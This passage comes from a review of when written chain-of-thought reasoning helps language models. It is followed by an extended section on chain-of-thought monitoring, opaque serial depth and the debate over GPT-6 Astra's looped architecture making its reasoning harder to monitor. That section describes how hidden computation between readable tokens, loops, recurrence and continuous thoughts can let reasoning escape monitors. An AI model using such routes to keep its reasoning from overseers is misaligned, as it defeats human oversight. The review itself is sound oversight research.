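| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries and reading comprehension) | 58.3 | 60.3 |
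| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Even on MMLU, a test of knowledge, the gain from chain of thought came largely from calculation. As much as 95% of it came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

The average gain on soft reasoning was small, but it varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained about 8 points, while Qwen2 7B lost 5. The average may therefore reflect the weaker models of 2024 as much as the tasks. Not every composed task benefits from chain of thought, either. It brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions take several hops, probably because models can often make a few hops through supplied text in a single pass.

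To find out why written steps help with mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first turned the problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. It then either answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or handed it to an external program that computed the answer. The plan alone usually accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and the external program did best in most cases. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting the model carry out a calculation and keep track of the results, which a model that can run code can usually do more reliably that way.

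These experiments tested ordinary models with prompts and excluded models trained specifically to reason at length, so the results date from just before reasoning models became common.

### Does serial depth predict the gain?

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) tested whether written steps help most on tasks with many dependent steps. Kurtulush compared short direct answers with written reasoning on five benchmarks and assigned each benchmark to a complexity class. "P-complete" means as hard as any problem in P, and L is the class of problems solvable with very little memory. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model wrote out its steps.

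| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | P-complete | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | P-complete | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | L | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |
| MMLU | TC0 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |

Written steps produce large and clear gains in mathematics, but complexity classes don't explain them. These classes apply to problems whose inputs can grow without limit, and a benchmark is a finite list of questions. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps. Even if they could be arbitrarily long, a chain of additions and multiplications by given numbers would still be in TC0, because constant-depth threshold circuits can add and multiply long lists of numbers.

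The treatment of ARC is also inconsistent. Kurtulush classes its questions as "sparse parity", which is in TC0. The paper then cites a proof that certain transformers can't compute parity, and calls this consistent with high direct scores on ARC. If the questions were parity problems and the proof applied, direct scores should be low. School science questions also have little to do with parity. Another language model's independent classifications matched the sparse parity label on only 1.5% of the questions.

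Kurtulush reports a correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain. But the calculation assigns each benchmark one of only two depths, so the correlation mostly reflects larger gains on mathematics than on MMLU and ARC.

Comparing problems within GSM8K gives better evidence, and needs no complexity classes. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy without written steps fell sharply as the number of calculations increased:

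| Calculations in the problem | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2 or 3 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4 to 6 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more (14 problems) | 7.1 | 92.9 |

If longer problems were also harder to understand, accuracy with written steps should have fallen more. The gain also stayed above 59 points for all three models on a version of the benchmark with different names and numbers, so memorised answers can't explain it.

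Claims that chain of thought lowers accuracy require especially careful scoring. An early draft of this study reported large losses on MMLU and ARC, but the scoring program had taken the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, which was usually A when the model discussed the options in order. The losses disappeared after Kurtulush corrected this. A second error had lowered the direct HumanEval score of Qwen2.5 32B from 62.2% to 15.9%, and the paper's breakdown by depth still averages to the incorrect 15.9%. The remaining loss of 28.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model could be real, but I would want it replicated before relying on it. Direct answers on HumanEval could also be up to 256 tokens long, so that comparison doesn't isolate a single pass.

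How much written steps help with a task also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra already answers nearly all grade-school word problems immediately, so written steps can add little there.

### How errors build up

If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the model never catches a mistake, it completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

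H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. A improvement that hardly shows on short tasks can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

A long chain can stay accurate if later steps repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each step spoils a correct result 1% of the time and repairs a wrong one 9% of the time. As the chain grows, the chance that the current result is correct levels off at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%. Without repairs, it would fall towards zero.

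In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues gave an influential early account of how errors accumulate. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming, and also trained models with and without scratchpads. They argued that models often rely on surface patterns instead of composing the steps. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 must end in 2 because 4 × 8 = 32, so a model can get the last digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication. They also derived conditions under which errors accumulate as a task gets wider or deeper. Their experiments predate reasoning models, and the theorems on chain of thought rule out the stronger conclusion that transformers can't perform such compositions at all.

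#### Adding numbers for a very long time

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. The model had all the information it needed and only had to look up each number and add it.

Even so, Qwen3 32B, answering without written reasoning, almost always got the first step right but completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Its accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the earlier answers in the conversation. More mistakes in the history made new mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models performed well with a long correct history, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

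Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. One possible reason is that their reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead of plausible continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the models worked on each turn more independently. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason.

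Another test measured how many numbers models could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even models with up to a trillion parameters couldn't add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 caught none of its errors, its result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition doesn't strictly require a serial chain, so these figures are a better measure of reliable execution than of serial depth.

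#### Why accuracy can fall suddenly

A fixed error rate per step makes accuracy decline smoothly with length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this fits real models poorly. They propose that small errors in attention add up across the text and cause a wrong answer only when they cross a threshold. In their formula, r measures the noise, c is the length of the task, and another parameter counts the directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two directions, the accuracy is

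a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 300 | 25% | 11% |

As noise accumulates, the model looks almost perfect on short tasks and then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer, even though it uses the same method throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fit most of the data well but failed completely on one task until they changed the problem.

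Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue for a stricter limit. In their puzzles, a model must find a series of moves that turns one arrangement into another. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 moves. Models that could use external programs solved 76 to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17 to 42% for chain of thought alone. Fine-tuning on solutions of optimal length added only 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take this as support for the view that the architecture sets the limit.

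I doubt the architecture sets the limit this low. The puzzles require searching for a solution as well as keeping track of the arrangement, so a failure could come from either. Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention spreading out over a longer text, but the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth their model needs. And the small transformers that He and colleagues trained combined 128 rearrangements almost perfectly when they wrote down each result.

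### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) started a long argument about what such failures mean. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The paper also used checker-jumping, block-stacking and river-crossing puzzles.

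"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping made little difference.

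In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could write. Models sometimes stopped early and explained that the pattern continued. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, but the researchers marked models as failing them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) identifies the same mistake. Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. That test was small, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result doesn't show whether a model could carry out the moves itself.

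Shojaee and colleagues then excluded the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but most of the failures remained. With eight disks, the solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the token limit, but the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that most of the failures came well before the token limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

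The failures were real, but they don't show that reasoning itself breaks down at some level of difficulty. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, because the number of moves grows so fast. Some results need another explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. The river-crossing failures come too early for accumulated errors to be a likely cause, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles were rare in the training data.

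Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, using nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again started high and fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a point that depended on the puzzle. Writing more didn't reliably help. The researchers take the abrupt drop as a sign that models rely on rough heuristics, but a sound method with occasional slips can produce the same curve, as the Tower of Hanoi calculation shows. On a related puzzle, the Tower of London, the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5, even without writing any steps.

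#### Catching mistakes along the way

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used voting to catch errors at each step. If three independent attempts at a step are each wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. Voting helps less when attempts share mistakes, as attempts by the same model often do, and someone has to divide the task into steps small enough to vote on. Still, the result is strong evidence that language models can execute long procedures.

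Reasoning models do some of this checking themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on benchmarks that require step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from mistakes two to three times as often as models without long reasoning. When neither kind of model made a detectable mistake, both were right 96 to 99% of the time. On LogiQA2, however, the models without long reasoning recovered more often and scored higher overall. The paper classes LogiQA2 as pattern matching, but the benchmark's creators designed it to test logical reasoning, so the classification doesn't explain much about this result.

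### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Even on tasks where written steps help, there can be too many of them. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model by Yuyang Wu and colleagues, in which a task of difficulty T is divided into N steps and a language model of strength M gets each step wrong with probability T/(NM). Smaller steps are easier, but if every step also carries a fixed risk of a slip, a longer chain has more chances to go wrong.

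With T/M = 0.5 and a 1% risk of a slip at each step, the chance of finishing correctly is 50% with one step, 56% with four, 49% with twenty and 37% with fifty. The best number of steps is roughly proportional to T/M, so harder tasks need longer chains and stronger models need shorter ones. This simple calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes, which is one of the main reasons long reasoning works.

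In experiments, accuracy often rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Models tend to write far too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Comparing long and short chains can mislead, though, because models write more when they have trouble with a problem.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) avoids this problem by interrupting the same chain at different points and asking for several answers at each. For six models, accuracy at the end of the chain was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its highest measured value. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck and the final accuracy can never exceed it. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged,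 which suggests that overthinking mainly wastes computation.

Having a model reconsider its answer can also do more good than harm, depending on the task. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), reconsidering raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crosswords, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. On Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, the models almost never succeeded, before or after reconsidering.

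#### Tasks that don't suit written reasoning

Written reasoning of any length may be unsuited to some tasks. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks where deliberation makes people less accurate. One was learning an artificial grammar. People see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow them too. They often do better by relying on intuition than by trying to state the rules. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored up to 36 points lower than GPT-4o did when answering directly. The two models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues also found that models did worse with reasoning when recognising faces and learning categories that contain exceptions.

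In 2025, Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and models that reasoned for longer had more opportunity to get distracted by those details.

Extended reasoning can still hurt newer models on some tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) measures how often models say things that contradict a known world. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on facts it could read directly from the context, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about causes and consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. Such questions can take several dependent steps, so extra depth may not help unless the model gets those steps right.

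Reasoning can also hurt on hard questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines questions about what people believe, including what one person thinks another thinks. Long reasoning hurt performance on the most complex questions, while extra reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks.

### Effects by type of task

The effects in this table come from different models and tests, so their direction is more informative than their relative size.

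| Feature of the task | Example | Effect of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | GSM8K and MATH | Accuracy up 54 to 68 points in three open models (Kurtulush) |
| Exact symbols | Formal logic and algorithms | Accuracy up 11 points on average in 14 models from 2024 (Sprague and colleagues) |
| Recall | School science questions | Accuracy up 0 to 3 points in three open models (Kurtulush) |
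| Perception: details stated in the context | Describing a known world | Errors down from 3.7% to 1.7% in Claude Opus 4.6 (*HalluWorld*) |
| Perception: visual recognition | Recognising faces | Accuracy down (Ryan Liu and colleagues) |
| Open-ended prediction | Working out consequences in a known world | Errors up from 20.1% to 25.2% in Claude Opus 4.6 (*HalluWorld*) |
| Implicit patterns | Artificial grammars | Accuracy up to 36 points lower in o1-preview than in GPT-4o without reasoning (Ryan Liu and colleagues) |

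## How much reasoning fits between readable tokens

When a model has to write down its intermediate results, people can read them too. Developers check them for signs that a model is planning something harmful, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. It works only if the important reasoning appears in the text, so it matters how much a model can work out between one written token and the next.

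*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that hard tasks force some of the reasoning into text. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, which requires somewhere to keep intermediate results. When the chain of dependent steps is long enough, a transformer has to keep those results in the text it writes. And because models learn from human writing, they normally use words much as people do.

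The argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing. A model may still write out its reasoning on easier tasks, such as grade-school word problems for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions take little planning. As models do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require text, and new architectures could remove the requirement altogether.

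### Counting the longest hidden path

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into a number, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that people can read. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens of the prompt and the tokens it writes. The definition has two parts:

depth(f) = longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes f

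opaque serial depth = largest value of depth(fᵤ) over all readable points u

The function fᵤ computes the readable point u from the other readable points. The size of the circuit for fᵤ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge lookup table could give any network a shallow circuit. If a model writes 100 tokens before its answer, its effective depth includes all 101 passes, but its opaque serial depth includes only one.

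Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Multiplying by a weight takes one operation. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds. Each hidden unit then takes one operation to apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
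| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The units in a layer run in parallel, so doubling the number of units in both hidden layers would add only one round to each of the two sums.

The same method works for Google's Gemma 3 models. The 1B version has 26 layers. Twenty-two of them attend only to the latest 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The layers have a combined depth of 4,442, and reading in a token and scoring the possible next ones adds 48, for a total of 4,490. The 27B version reaches 11,662 at its maximum of about 128,000 tokens. It has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, largely because its layers are much wider.

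### Why these are upper bounds

Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, but there is no practical way to find that circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore counted the operations in the network as it stands, which gives an upper bound on the true depth, since a shallower circuit may exist. They also wrote a program that calculates the depth from a model's code. It gives 5,728 for the 1B model and 14,856 for the 27B, about 28% more than the hand counts, because it misses shortcuts such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards.

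In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research recalculated the 1B model's depth and got 1,954. Its rules let one gate apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so a gate can do several operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. The result therefore depends heavily on the counting rules. Redwood recommends that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same rules for both.

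Depth can also include operations that contribute little to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalises sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 operations to its longest path by Redwood's count. These operations can't contribute much because they use no learned weights, and Redwood considers the high total a flaw in its definition of depth.

Comparisons between designs are also hard to interpret when the models differ in other ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixtures of experts probably reduce depth. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference. Gemma also has extra normalisation steps in every layer.

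### Recurrence, loops and continuous thoughts

The bounds are more useful for comparing how depth grows in different architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors and T the number of tokens. The last column uses the values for Gemma 3 1B, which are L = 26, D = 1,152 and T = 32,768. It leaves out constant factors, so only large differences mean much.

| Architecture | Depth grows as | Example |
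|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 676 |
| Looped transformer, R loops | R·L(log T + log D) | 2,704 for 4 loops |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 361,000 |
| Continuous thoughts, K thoughts | K·L(log T + log D) | 676,000 for 1,000 thoughts |

In a recurrent network, each token passes a hidden state to the next. A hidden path can go up through L layers and along T tokens, so its length can grow to about L + T. A continuous thought feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer, so the path can go through all L layers again with each thought, and its length can grow to about L times the number of thoughts. If a model can store hidden vectors between conversations and build on them later, L, T and D no longer limit the path's length.

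The figure for recurrent models is also an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. Redwood points out that Mamba, a recurrent design, normally runs one token at a time but has an equivalent parallel form that is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

The looped case follows from the same rule. There is no readable token between one loop and the next, so the path runs through every loop. If a model has P input layers, a block of B layers that runs R times and C output layers, the depth grows as

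(P + R·B + C)(log T + log D)

If Gemma 3 1B ran all its layers four times per token, its bound would rise from 4,490 to 48 + 4 × 4,442 = 17,816, well above the 27B model's.

This assumes that a new position can't read results from later loops while it is still on an earlier one. The memory-saving version of Ouro breaks this assumption because it keeps only the last loop's keys and values. The first loop at a new position then reads what the last loop computed at earlier positions, so information gets from late layers to early ones without becoming a token. With 24 layers and four loops, every new token can add 72 layers to the hidden path, so the depth grows with the length of the text. The title of a post on GPT-6 Astra, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, refers to this kind of risk.

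Every figure also depends on what counts as readable. If people could reliably decode continuous thoughts, each thought would count as readable and the depth would fall to roughly that of one pass. Redwood counts a written token as readable if the model learned its meaning from ordinary text, even if later training garbles the chain of thought. This definition lets a company calculate the depth before it trains a model, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought will be legible.

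### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

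Looping, or reusing layers, doesn't by itself suppress the visible chain of thought, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out. It adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. Some of the coverage overstated its effects, including Kahn's claim that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Kahn also reports that looping can cut computing power by 50 to 90%, whereas controlled comparisons mainly found savings in stored parameters.

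OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X on 2 September (date inferred from TNW, 2026) that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the statement. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues also said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

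Pachocki promised more architectural details later. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), last updated on 29 September, doesn't give the number of layers or loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that there are three or four loops, assuming that one pass through Astra's layers is shallower than GPT-4.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much shallower than a model that reasons through thousands of continuous thoughts. But it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because Redwood thinks those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. By comparison, Redwood estimates that ordinary scaling doubles depth only every three to four years.

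A factor of two in depth may also matter more than it seems. Experts in circuit complexity told Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. *Think Fast* estimated from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

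*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that, on arithmetic in which each step depends on the one before, Astra's 50% horizon without reasoning tokens was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. The post concludes that the depth of the computation graph is a poor guide to what a model can do. That may be true, but the result doesn't contradict Pachocki, since the *Think Fast* estimate predicts roughly this gain from doubling the depth.

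#### Could OpenAI add more loops?

A model with 32 layers that runs them twice has the same depth as one with 64 separate layers, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. But a developer can change the number of loops later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood noted that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now.

Raising such a setting doesn't always help. Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, while Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers, benefits from many more. Whether Astra behaves like Ouro or Huginn depends on how OpenAI trained it.

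### Why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the system card calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial. In OpenAI's main tests, a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers questions about what Astra did. OpenAI attributes most of the decrease to shorter, less informative chains of thought. With longer chains, the difference mostly disappears, though not on every test.

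OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument, because tasks that require written reasoning still leave readable traces. But Astra can do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, so the argument now covers fewer tasks.

One explanation is that Astra is more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought: models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers often have to supervise; they are getting better at controlling their own reasoning; and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning. None of these reasons is a change of architecture. Raschka agrees that extra loops could reduce the number of written steps, but notes that a larger model would have the same effect.

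The other explanation for the decrease in monitorability is the architecture. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, but doesn't claim to know. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not specifically responsible for Astra's greater ability to control its chain of thought. However, that claim is only about control, and the decrease in monitorability comes mostly from short, uninformative chains.

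The two explanations overlap. Looping improves a model's predictions for a given number of stored parameters, so some of the "better pretraining" in Pachocki's list could come from loops. Shorter chains of thought explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but a deeper model and a more capable model would both write shorter chains. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability that differ in their number of loops.

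In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, Redwood asks AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures but might not need to see the designs, because interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false claims could be enough.

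Companies could also report how much a new method improves both answers given without written reasoning and overall ability. If looping improved those answers much more than past gains in overall ability would predict, that would be evidence for the architectural explanation. If the two rose together as before, greater overall ability would be the more likely cause.
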